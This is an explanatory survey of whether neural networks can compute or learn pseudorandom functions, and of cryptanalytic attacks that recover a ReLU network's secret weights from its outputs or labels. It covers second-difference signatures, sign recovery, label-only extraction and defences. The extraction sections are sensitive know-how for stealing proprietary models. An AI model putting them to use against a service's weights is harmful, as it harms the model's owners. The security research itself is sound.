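Trained image classifiers usually give the same answer after a small random change to the input, unlike a pseudorandom function. But people train classifiers to be stable, so this doesn't show that training can't produce a pseudorandom function. Networks with hand-set weights can compute one-way and pseudorandom functions, so gradient descent might also find such weights if the training data required them.

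### Average sensitivity

For a function f of n bits with a one-bit output, the average sensitivity is the expected number of single-bit flips that change the output at a random input x:

Σᵢ Pr[ f(x ⊕ eᵢ) ≠ f(x) ]

| Function of 100 bits | Output | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones is even | 100 |
| Random function | An independent coin flip for each input, then fixed | About 50 |
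| Majority | Whether more than half of the bits are 1 | About 8 |
| First bit | A copy of the first bit | 1 |

Majority has a low value because flipping a bit can change the answer only if the input has exactly 50 or 51 ones. Each case comes up about 8% of the time, and about half of the flips then change the answer.

A pseudorandom function needs an average sensitivity close to n/2, because otherwise it would fail the avalanche test. But a function can have this sensitivity without being pseudorandom. For example, the parity of 50 chosen bits out of 100 has an average sensitivity of 50, but flipping any given bit either always changes the output or never does.

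### Why transformers favour insensitive functions

Transformers have trouble learning parity, although older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn it easily. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak showed that the transformer architecture can compute parity. They set a transformer's weights by hand to do it, but could not find such weights by training.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute transformers' difficulty with sensitive functions to the averages that attention computes. Flipping one of n input bits typically changes these averages by only about 1/n, so the network has to magnify the change greatly before the output can flip. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which may be tiny. But a slight change to the weights then increases the standard deviation and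 removes most of the magnification.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by adding a tiny random vector to the weights and taking the mean squared change in the output. They proved that for a wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, this change is at least about

(average sensitivity) / n

on very long inputs, however small the added vector. For parity the bound is 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority it shrinks towards zero. A function that looks random would give 1/2, so a transformer that computes a pseudorandom function in a single pass must be fragile too. Gradient descent tends to settle where small changes to the weights do little harm, and these solutions are the opposite.

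The theorem describes the solutions, not the path that training takes, and it applies only in the limit of long inputs. At short lengths, training sometimes succeeds. Hahn and Rofin averaged 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits and found that fragility rose sharply when the error fell to zero. In tests with 4 to 30 bits, the fragility of parity networks rose with length, while that of networks trained on majority or the first bit was orders of magnitude lower.

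They also trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, showing them 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs. The remaining outputs can't be predicted from the examples, so the way a network fills them in shows its bias. Over all 1,024 inputs, the functions the transformers learned had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, and the difference was largest with the fewest examples.

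### How rare the sensitive settings are

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied how much of the space of possible weights sensitive functions occupy. They counted insensitive inputs, at which no single flip changes the output. With probability 1, a transformer with random weights, width D and L layers has at least

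N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

insensitive inputs of length N, once N is large enough. Parity has none, so random weights almost surely fail to compute it on long inputs. A truly random function has one insensitive input on average, and about 37% of random functions have none.

This bias does not exclude pseudorandom functions, because a polynomial number of insensitive inputs among 2^N possible inputs would be far too few for a tester to find.

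The theorem also applies only to very long inputs. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the bound is about N^59. This exceeds the total number of inputs until N reaches about 535, so the theorem has no effect at shorter lengths. The theorem also rules out copying the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths.

In experiments by Kövér and colleagues, random transformers were insensitive on most inputs, and this bias toward insensitivity persisted after training. Deep random tanh networks can come close to the avalanche property, so the bias depends on the architecture.

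### Training on noisy inputs

Errors in the training inputs can push transformers further towards simple functions. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, flipped each input bit with probability p but computed the label from the clean input. They tested whether transformers trained on these data computed the right labels for clean inputs.

Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise flips each bit with probability p = 25%. When the three noisy bits are all 1, the clean bits were all 1 with probability 0.75³, or 42%. The best guess is therefore always 0, so a learner that does as well as possible on the noisy data learns a constant function. Peters and colleagues found that the best predictor for noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the true function. Transformers typically failed to recover random functions of a few bits, even when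 their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

Parity is an exception, because the best guess is the parity of the noisy bits. Transformers sometimes learned the parity of 4 bits out of 20 despite the noise, and did so more often than LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. But the correlation between the noisy parity and the label shrinks quickly as the number of bits grows. If 10% of the bits are flipped, the two match about 70% of the time for 4 bits and 50.0007% of the time for 50. Recovering a large parity from such data is the problem of learning parity with noise, which researchers believe is intractable for every algorithm.

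### Learning a pseudorandom function from examples

No efficient learner, whatever its architecture, can predict a pseudorandom function's output on new inputs with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Suppose a learner sees polynomially many examples of F(k, ·), which has a one-bit output and a secret random key k, and then correctly predicts the output for a new input with probability 1/2 + ε. A tester given an unknown function can collect examples from it, run the learner on them and check one prediction. If the function is truly random, the prediction is right with probability exactly 1/2. The tester therefore distinguishes F(k, ·) from a random function with advantage ε, which must be negligible by the definition of a pseudorandom function.

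The argument covers gradient descent on any network with any polynomial amount of data, even if the learner chooses the inputs. It does not directly cover a network trained for some other purpose, whose weights might happen to act as a key. But if a network learned its task from examples and generalises well, someone else with similar data could train a second network that predicts most of its answers. The first network is therefore not pseudorandom on inputs like its training data.

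### Parity and gradient descent

Gaussian elimination learns parities from a number of examples proportional to the input length. Gradient descent does much worse.

The older explanation for why networks fail to learn parities does not account for their failure on one particular function, such as the parity of all the bits. It is that statistical-query algorithms receive only averages. There are 2^d parities on d bits, and any one average reveals little about most of them. Every such algorithm therefore fails on some parity, but that parity might differ between algorithms.

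Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved a result for each fixed parity. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which can compute the parity of m bits exactly with m + 1 units. The training method is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step, starting from Gaussian weights. The score is the average product of the network's output and the correct answer of +1 or −1, so a perfect network scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Unless the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in m, training almost surely ends with a score of at most

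e^(−m/18)

in absolute value. For the parity of 1,000 bits, with 1,001 hidden units and noise of size 0.001, the theorem covers about 200,000 steps and puts the score below 10^(−24). For 100 bits, the constants are too weak to say much.

The proof shows that the gradient is tiny almost everywhere. A hidden unit is active for inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and its gradient depends on how strongly being on that side correlates with parity. For a random hyperplane, the expected square of this correlation is below 6e^(−m/4). The correlation is much larger if all the relevant weights are equal, but random weights are almost never close to equal. Training therefore moves the weights at random, mostly because of the added noise.

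The result depends on the training method and the starting weights. Shoshani and Shamir note that gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its initial weights are designed so that training carries out Gaussian elimination. Parity is also useless as a cryptographic function because Gaussian elimination can recover it. Gradient descent's failure to learn a function is therefore weak evidence that the function is secure.

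### Small networks that no efficient algorithm can learn

Cryptographic assumptions imply limits on all efficient learning algorithms, including those that return a program other than a network. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, start from a proposal by Oded Goldreich. It uses a secret string of n bits and a public list of small groups of positions, and applies the same simple function to the bits in each group. The assumption is that the output, which is much longer than the secret, looks random to any efficient tester.

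This becomes a learning problem if a description of each group is the input and the corresponding output bit is its label. A small network with the secret in its weights computes the labels exactly. If an algorithm could learn the network from examples, it could predict later bits of the string, so the string would not look random. Daniely and Vardi extended this approach to ReLU networks of depth 3 with Gaussian inputs.

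*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extends the hardness results to networks with a single hidden layer when the labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The hard-to-learn networks compute a zigzag wave that oscillates rapidly along a secret direction in the input space. A ReLU network can represent such a wave exactly over any bounded range, with one hidden unit per bend. The labels look like noise to anyone who does not know the direction. If quantum computers cannot efficiently approximate the length of the shortest vector in a general lattice, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than always guessing the average label.

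Both results concern networks chosen to be hard. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi proved that random networks of constant depth are learnable in polynomial time, so small size alone does not make a network hard to learn.

### One-way functions can be easy to learn

One-way functions need not be hard to learn, because their definitions are meant to be public. Ajtai's function, Ax mod q, is easy to learn. An input with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere returns the i-th column of A, so one query per column reveals the whole function. Finding collisions in it is still as hard as solving certain lattice problems.

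A one-way function can also have low sensitivity. In Goldreich's proposal, each output bit depends on a fixed number k of secret bits, so its average sensitivity is at most k however long the secret is. If the groups of k bits are fixed and the secret is the input, the resulting function is a candidate one-way function. It lacks the avalanche property, and a preference for insensitive functions would not stop a network from learning it.

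Gradient descent would still have difficulty finding the right bits. A candidate that Daniely and Vardi discuss combines the parity of some bits with the majority of others. Under the conjecture they cite, the smallest secure version uses 6 bits for the parity and 37 for the majority. With 1,000 input bits, there are more than 10^15 possible groups of six. This number grows only polynomially with the input length, but gradient descent would have little information about which group is correct.

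### Training on intermediate steps

Many of these difficulties disappear if the training data include the intermediate steps of the computation. For parity, a network can output a running result, so that each step depends on only two bits, the previous result and one new input bit. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers this way, the solutions stayed robust to small changes in the weights even for inputs of around 300 bits.

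Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a single neuron can simulate any circuit of s threshold gates by repeatedly reading the sequence so far and appending its output. The simulation takes a number of steps proportional to s². Some steps produce the gates' values and the rest produce zeros.

The neuron uses the same weights at every step, and each weight applies to the value a fixed number of steps back, so two connections between gates that span the same distance would have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. With gates at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for example, the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so each connection gets its own weight.

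If the training data contain every intermediate value, each step gives a linear condition on the weights, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. This works for any polynomial-time computation, including a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Assuming one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn these computations in general from only the inputs and final answers.

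The two results are consistent because a pseudorandom function is meant to be secure only against someone who sees just its inputs and outputs. Whoever prepares the intermediate values must know the key or look inside a device that uses it. So training can produce a network that computes a pseudorandom function, but only if the training data reveal the secret.

Magen and colleagues trained one neuron on the complete activations of an image network for 4,000 pictures. The neuron matched the network's output on 99.5% of test pictures, although the training did not use the network's weights. A cipher would be a much larger task, since a circuit with 10,000 gates needs on the order of 100 million steps. Written reasoning in ordinary training data also omits most of the intermediate values that the theorem requires.

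### What networks learn about ciphers

Cryptographers have also trained networks on real ciphers. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained one on Speck32/64, a small block cipher designed by the US National Security Agency that encrypts 32 bits at a time in 22 rounds. The network receives two ciphertexts and classifies the original messages as either having a particular fixed difference or being unrelated. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, lists its accuracy next to that of a standard method, which looks up the probability of the difference between the two ciphertexts.

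| Rounds of Speck | Standard method | Gohr's network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

At eight rounds, the network does only slightly better than random guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. An attacker with about 10,000 pairs, all of the same kind, could still detect the effect.

An attacker can extend the attack to a few more rounds by guessing the keys of the last rounds, decrypting with them and checking whether the network recognises the result. Gohr used this method to recover keys from 11 rounds with an estimated 2^38 operations, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack. Later attacks with neural networks have reached 13 of the 22 rounds.

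The network beat the standard method even though that method used the full table of difference probabilities. Gohr tested why by XORing both ciphertexts in a pair with the same random mask, which leaves their difference unchanged. The network could still tell masked pairs from unmasked ones, so it was using something besides the difference. Benamira and colleagues traced the extra information to differences one and two rounds before the end, which the ciphertexts partly reveal. They built a distinguisher that used no neural network and was about as accurate for five to seven rounds. The network had learned the kind of differential statistics that cryptanalysts already use.

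Detecting these statistics does not require a complicated network. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restricted the weights of a network for six-round Speck to −1, 0 and 1. The network needed 13.9% as many operations as Gohr's, and its accuracy fell by 2.87%. Other researchers have applied the approach to different ciphers and attacks. For example, *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) uses pairs of messages related by both a rotation and a fixed difference.

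Training a network to recognise a statistical trace of a cipher is much easier than training it to reproduce the cipher. Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, considered networks that learn to encrypt under one unknown key from examples alone. After two rounds of AES-128, each output bit depends on only 32 of the 128 input bits, so a table of 2^32 (about 4 billion) entries would fully describe that output bit. The network would also have to learn which 32 input bits matter, and in their experiments the training effort grew exponentially with the number of irrelevant bits. They wrote that no neural network had fully emulated even two rounds.

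Bellini and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on only part of such a table can predict the rest no better than chance. This is true of a random function, whose values are independent. But AES has a public design and a 128-bit key, so a few input-output pairs are usually consistent with only one key, which fixes every other output. The obstacle for the network is the computation needed to find that key.

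## Recovering a network's weights from its outputs

An attacker can also treat a trained network itself as a cipher. Many companies keep a network's weights secret but let customers send inputs and read outputs. The architecture (the number of layers and the number of neurons in each) corresponds to the cipher's public algorithm, and the weights correspond to the key. Recovering the weights means inverting the function that maps weights to input-output behaviour, and any weights that produce the same behaviour count as a preimage.

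Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn certain small networks from random examples. But an attacker who chooses the inputs can aim each query at a particular neuron.

### One neuron

Suppose the secret network is

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 4) + 1

and the attacker can only ask for its values. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 1 and 7, so the second difference is

f(3) + f(1) − 2f(2) = 7 + 1 − 2 = 6

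A straight line has a second difference of zero, so the graph must bend somewhere between 1 and 3. The attacker finds the bend by measuring the slope on each side. The graph follows y = 1 on the left and y = 6x − 11 on the right, and the two lines meet at x = 2. Cryptanalysts call this a critical point, an input at which a neuron's total is zero. The slope changes there by 6, the product of the weights 2 and 3.

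Queries to the network 3 · ReLU(2x − 4) + 1 cannot reveal the weights 2 and 3 separately, because 6 · ReLU(x − 2) + 1 has the same value at every x. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to change a ReLU network's weights without changing its function. One is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The other is to reorder the neurons in a layer. Attackers therefore look for an equivalent network, which is just as useful to them as the original.

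### Signatures

Second differences also work when a neuron has several inputs and many neighbours. Suppose the neuron from the beginning, with weights (2, −1, 3) and bias 1, sits in the first layer of a larger network, and the later layers multiply its output by 4 near the input (0, 1, 0), where its total is zero. The attacker moves the input from this point by a small step ε in some direction and in the opposite direction, then computes the second difference. As long as no other neuron switches, the rest of the network is linear and cancels out, leaving only the target neuron's contribution from the side where it is on.

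| Direction | Second difference divided by ε |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 8 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 12 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 20 |

The first three rows show that the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3. In the fourth row, the effects of the first two inputs partly cancel (8 − 4), so their weights have opposite signs. In the fifth row, the effects of the first and third inputs add up (8 + 12), so their weights have the same sign. The weights are therefore a multiple of (2, −1, 3). The total at (0, 1, 0) is zero, so the bias is 1 on the same scale. These numbers, known up to a common factor, are the neuron's signature.

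Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov introduced this attack in 2020, taking the idea from differential cryptanalysis. In general, the second difference in a direction Δ is

c · ε · |w · Δ|

where w is the neuron's weight vector and c is a constant that depends on the later layers.

### Signs

The common factor may be negative. A neuron with weights (−2, 1, −3) and bias −1 has the same critical points as the original but is active exactly where the original is inactive. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, replacing one with the other only adds a linear term, which the attacker cannot detect from second differences. The attacker must determine the sign before recovering the next layer, because that layer's inputs depend on it.

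Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered the sign of a neuron's weights by looking for a change to the input that alters that neuron's total but no other total in its layer. If the network's output stays the same, the neuron is off. Such a change may not exist when a layer is wider than the one before it, and in that case they tried every combination of signs for the layer. This takes up to 65,536 attempts for 16 neurons and up to 2^256 for 256 neurons.

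In 2024 Canales-Martínez and others, including Shamir, found a method called the neuron wiggle, which usually takes polynomial time. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The attacker chooses a small change that moves the target neuron's total by some amount D and each of the other d − 1 totals by only about D/√d. The layer's output then moves by about 1.4D if the target neuron is on and by about D if it is off, so a larger effect on the final output suggests that the neuron is on. The attacker repeats the test at many critical points and takes a vote.

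Networks with leaky units can also be extracted. PReLU is a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative totals is learned in training. The first sign test fails on PReLU because a negative total still affects the output, and the wiggle is less reliable. But Chen and colleagues found that the slopes on the two sides of a critical point reveal both the sign and the learned parameter, and they extracted complete PReLU networks. They also found that second-difference attacks, including their own, fail on networks whose layers widen sharply.

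### From one layer to the next

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat the second layer as if it came first. The formula for the second difference still holds if the attacker replaces Δ with the change it causes in the first layer's outputs.

But a first-layer neuron that is off near a critical point outputs zero, so the second differences there can't be used to find the weight on its output. One critical point might give the signature (2, 6, ?, 8) and another (1, 3, 5, ?). The first two entries have the same ratio in both, so the attacker concludes that both points belong to the same neuron and combines them into (1, 3, 5, 4). The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

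According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 attack took under an hour and 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries to extract a 100,000-parameter network trained on handwritten digits. It worked only on networks with up to three hidden layers. The 2024 paper reported recovering all but ten of the signs in a network with 1.2 million parameters and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but its experiments assumed that the attacker had already found the signatures.

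### Going deeper

That assumption mattered when Foerster and others tried the whole attack on a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. After 36 hours they had found only 6 of the 16 signatures in the fourth layer, even though they took the first three layers as known. Testing more critical points often did not make the wiggle's votes clearer.

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. First, a layer with few active neurons limits how the attacker can vary the values reaching later layers. If only two neurons in the first layer are active, every small change to the input moves the second layer's outputs within a plane, even if three neurons are active in that second layer. The second differences then fit a line of possible signatures. Another critical point of the same neuron gives a different line, and the true signature lies where the two meet, after allowing for the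 unknown scale. In one test network, only about 6% of the critical points in the fourth layer gave a unique signature on their own. Intersecting the sets of solutions made at least 90% of the layer's critical points usable.

The second problem is that critical points from deeper layers can seem to belong to the layer under attack. If the neurons in between stay in the same state, a deeper neuron depends linearly on the target layer, so its critical points give matching but false signatures. To detect these, the attacker follows the surface of critical points that a signature predicts. If the real surface bends where no known neuron switches, the signature belongs to a deeper layer. False signatures are rarer in wide networks. In the fourth layer of a network 256 neurons wide, 3 of the 189 groups of matching signatures were false.

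To recover the neurons' signs, Liu and colleagues used the clearest wiggle votes and solved a system of linear equations for the remaining neurons. On the network with 1.2 million parameters, they recovered every sign correctly, compared with 15 errors using the wiggle alone. As in the 2024 experiment, they treated the earlier layers as known.

They then ran complete attacks, without such help, on three much smaller networks. Each had eight hidden layers.

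| | Digits, 8 neurons per layer | Small colour photos, 8 per layer | Digits, 16 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 3,072 | 784 |
| Queries | About 300 million | About 930 million | – |
| Time | 1.8 hours | 19.5 hours | – |
| Weights that matter, recovered | 99.68% | 99.90% | Stopped at layer 7 |
| Inputs that need no missing weight | 74.8% | 73.5% | – |
| Largest relative error on about that share of inputs | 0.00003 | 0.00036 | – |

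The percentages of recovered weights overstate how well the attacks worked. In the photo network, about 98% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. A single missing weight in the fourth layer affected nearly a quarter of the inputs. The attackers measured such effects on random inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000, so the figures are a poor guide to accuracy on normal pictures.

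Small numerical errors build up from layer to layer and eventually stop the attack. When the attackers treated all earlier layers of the third network as known, they recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every deeper layer. In the complete attack, that share fell to 76% by the seventh layer.

### When the attacker sees only a label

Most image classifiers return probabilities or only the most likely label, rather than raw scores. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a raw score can carry up to 64 bits.

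A label-only attacker can still see where the answer changes. Suppose a classifier with two inputs answers "cat" whenever

y > 3 · ReLU(2x − 4) + 1

The border between "cat" and the other label is then the graph of the first example. For any x, the attacker can find the height of the border by repeatedly halving an interval, which takes about 40 queries for 12 decimal places. By following the border, the attacker finds that it is level up to x = 2 and then rises with slope 6. The bend reveals the neuron, as the second difference did.

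With more inputs, the border is a surface made of flat pieces, and each bend is a flat set with two dimensions fewer than the input space. Two different bends from the same first-layer neuron are enough to determine its signature. The first label-only attack, from 2024, took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and others published one they described as polynomial. To find a neuron's sign, it follows the border on both sides of a bend and measures the distance to the point where a later neuron switches. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the target neuron is on. For trained networks, the team tested this step by reading the network's internal states, which a real attacker could not do.

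### Whether label-only extraction is really polynomial

The 2025 attack needs to find bends from every neuron. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo argue that this becomes unrealistic in deep networks, because some neurons almost never switch. They trained networks with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer on pictures of digits and clothing, then fed them random Gaussian inputs. In each layer, they found the neuron that was on least often and the one that was off least often. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth.

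The attack found a neuron's bends at a rate proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of inputs for which the neuron is on. A neuron that is off for one input in a million therefore turns up about 250,000 times less often than one that is off half the time.

A neuron that is always on affects the output, and missing even one puts an unavoidable error into the signatures of the next layer. Liu and colleagues had treated these neurons as harmless in the raw-output setting, on the grounds that the last layer absorbs them. A neuron that is always off has no effect on the output, so missing one does no harm.

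Ito, Miura and Todo also propose a way around the problem, called cross-layer extraction. Suppose x stays between −10 and 10 and a neuron computes h = ReLU(2x + 100), which is always on. If the next neuron computes ReLU(3h − 290), together they compute ReLU(6x + 10). The attacker can recover the 6 and the 10 from the second neuron's bends without seeing the first neuron switch. The recovered network is wrong only for inputs that switch the first neuron off.

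Whether the attack is polynomial depends partly on what counts as success. Recovering every neuron by watching it switch seems to take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth, at least in the networks tested. Neurons that rarely switch are less of an obstacle to the weaker goal of matching the network on all but a tiny share of inputs.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) credit cross-layer extraction with handling the always-on neurons. Their paper, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, reduces the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same neuron. The 2025 attack runs a slow calculation on every pair of bends, and its designers acknowledged that this step would take weeks in a real attack without further optimisation. Chen and colleagues instead compute an approximate signature from each bend and check whether two signatures are nearly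 parallel. For 2,000 bends, this cut the time from about 847 hours to about a minute.

On a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, the attack used only output labels to recover the signatures of the first two layers and of 26 neurons in the third. The first layer took about 21 million queries, the second 1.8 billion and the third 4.9 billion. The attack also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network, in under 13 hours with about 2 billion queries. These layers have only about 2,550 weights, because a convolutional layer applies the same few weights across the whole image.

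### A complete label-only attack

Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) achieved the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. An updated version of the 2025 paper had already demonstrated a complete attack, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

The new method for finding signs needs no extra queries. On the side of a bend where the neuron is on, its weights help determine which way the border faces. The angle between the border and the neuron's weights therefore varies more on that side across many bends. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method found the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested, using about 50 bends per neuron.

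The complete attack was tested on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. The rate of agreement might be higher or lower on real images.

Recovering weights is still difficult for larger networks and harder images. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two classifiers of small colour photos from recovered weight directions and labels. The copies agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, even though the method used privileged access to the originals' gradients and internal values. They also point out that high agreement would not prove the weights are right, because very different networks can give the same labels on a test set.

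### Hiding the architecture

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each, but keeping this secret gives little protection. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the widths layer by layer by guessing a width and continuing the attack. If a layer has three neurons and the attacker guesses five, each weight list recovered from the next layer ends in two zeros, such as (1.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0, 0), so the attacker can tell that the guess was two too high. A separate test during sign recovery detects a guess that is too low. Shen and colleagues extracted complete networks this way from raw outputs.

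A convolutional network's structure shows even more directly in its recovered weights. If a neuron takes input from a 5 × 5 patch of the image, its recovered weights are zero outside those 25 pixels. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, used such patterns to recover the exact architecture of every convolutional network they tested, whether the attacker saw raw outputs or only labels.

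### Limited precision and rounding

Second differences subtract nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors can make them useless. With a step of about 10^(−6) around x = 2, the first example has a second difference of about 0.000006. This is easy to measure in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic the error can reach about 1%, and in 16-bit arithmetic the outputs all round to 1, so the second difference is 0.

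An attacker who sees several output scores can reduce the error in the recovered weights. When one neuron switches on or off, the slopes of all the scores change by multiples of the same weight vector. Abad and colleagues combine these measurements into one estimate. This takes no extra queries because each one returns all the scores. The method helped most at 32-bit precision.

Deliberately rounding the outputs works no better as a defence. If the network in the first example rounds its answers to two decimal places, a step of 10^(−6) shows nothing, but a step of 0.5 gives the values 1, 1 and 4, and the attacker can use these to calculate the slope change of 6 with an error below 1%. However, a large step is more likely to make other neurons switch as well. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that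 Noman and others found in tests that rounding stopped the original attack but not one that used larger steps. Returning only a label is an extreme form of rounding, and it does not prevent extraction either.

### A defence that lasted about a year

In 2025 Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, the first defence designed specifically against these attacks. It adds a penalty during training that makes pairs of neurons in the first layer learn similar weights:

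penalty = λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Neurons with similar weights were expected to switch at nearly the same inputs, so each second difference would combine the effects of both. An attacker who cannot recover the first layer cannot recover the later ones. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

Wu and colleagues found that the attacks had failed for some reason other than neurons switching together. They moved the input in 1,571 directions around each critical point and counted how often two first-layer neurons switched together. With steps of up to 10^(−4.5), this never happened in the six protected networks. With steps of 10^(−4), it happened in only one network, in 15 of about 300,000 trials. Two neurons with similar weights can still switch at different inputs, so a small enough step switches only one of them.

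The attack failed later, when it grouped signatures by neuron. For networks with 784 inputs, the original program matched two signatures if as few as ten of their weights agreed after rescaling. Similar neurons often passed this test by accident, and a few false matches were enough to merge all the neurons into one group. Wu and colleagues replaced the test with one that compares the biases and all the weights that both signatures contain. The share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors below one in a million.

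They did not extract complete networks. But the recommended setup protects only the first layer, so an attacker who recovered it would then face ordinary layers. Their study also leaves out defences that act while the network is in use, such as query limits. A service would almost certainly notice hundreds of millions of strange inputs from one customer.

### The distance to large language models

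None of these attacks comes close to extracting a large language model. They depend on changing an input by a tiny amount, which isn't possible with text. Language models also use smooth activation functions, which have no sharp bends, and attention, which multiplies inputs by one another. They usually run at 16-bit precision or lower. Researchers have begun to publish attacks on networks with other activation functions, but discrete inputs would still be a problem.

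Size is another obstacle. The complete attack on the photo network took about 37,000 queries for each of its roughly 25,000 weights. At that rate, recovering a model with 8 billion weights would take about 3 × 10^14 queries, or more than 9,000 years at a thousand queries per second. The 2020 attack needed only about 30 queries per weight, but it worked only on shallow networks. At its rate, the same model would take less than eight years.

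The fixed matrix that turns a language model's final state into token scores is easier to study than the rest of the model. If the final state has 4,096 coordinates, the lists of scores for all possible prompts lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,096 precise lists can therefore usually work out the model's width, but learns nothing about the layers before the last one.

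### Why ciphers resist these attacks

Extraction works because a ReLU network is exactly linear around almost every input. The attacker can solve equations inside one linear region, then cross into the next, where only one neuron has switched on or off. Block cipher designers prevent attackers from isolating S-boxes one at a time in this way by making even a one-bit change reach many of them within a few rounds.

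The repaired AES network shows that a ReLU network can resist extraction too, because the only bends an attacker can see belong to its public rounding and masking steps. The same repair works for any pseudorandom function, and no efficient learner can predict such a function on new inputs. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient attack can extract every ReLU network, even with exact raw outputs. The attacks succeed on small trained networks because most of their important neurons leave visible bends.
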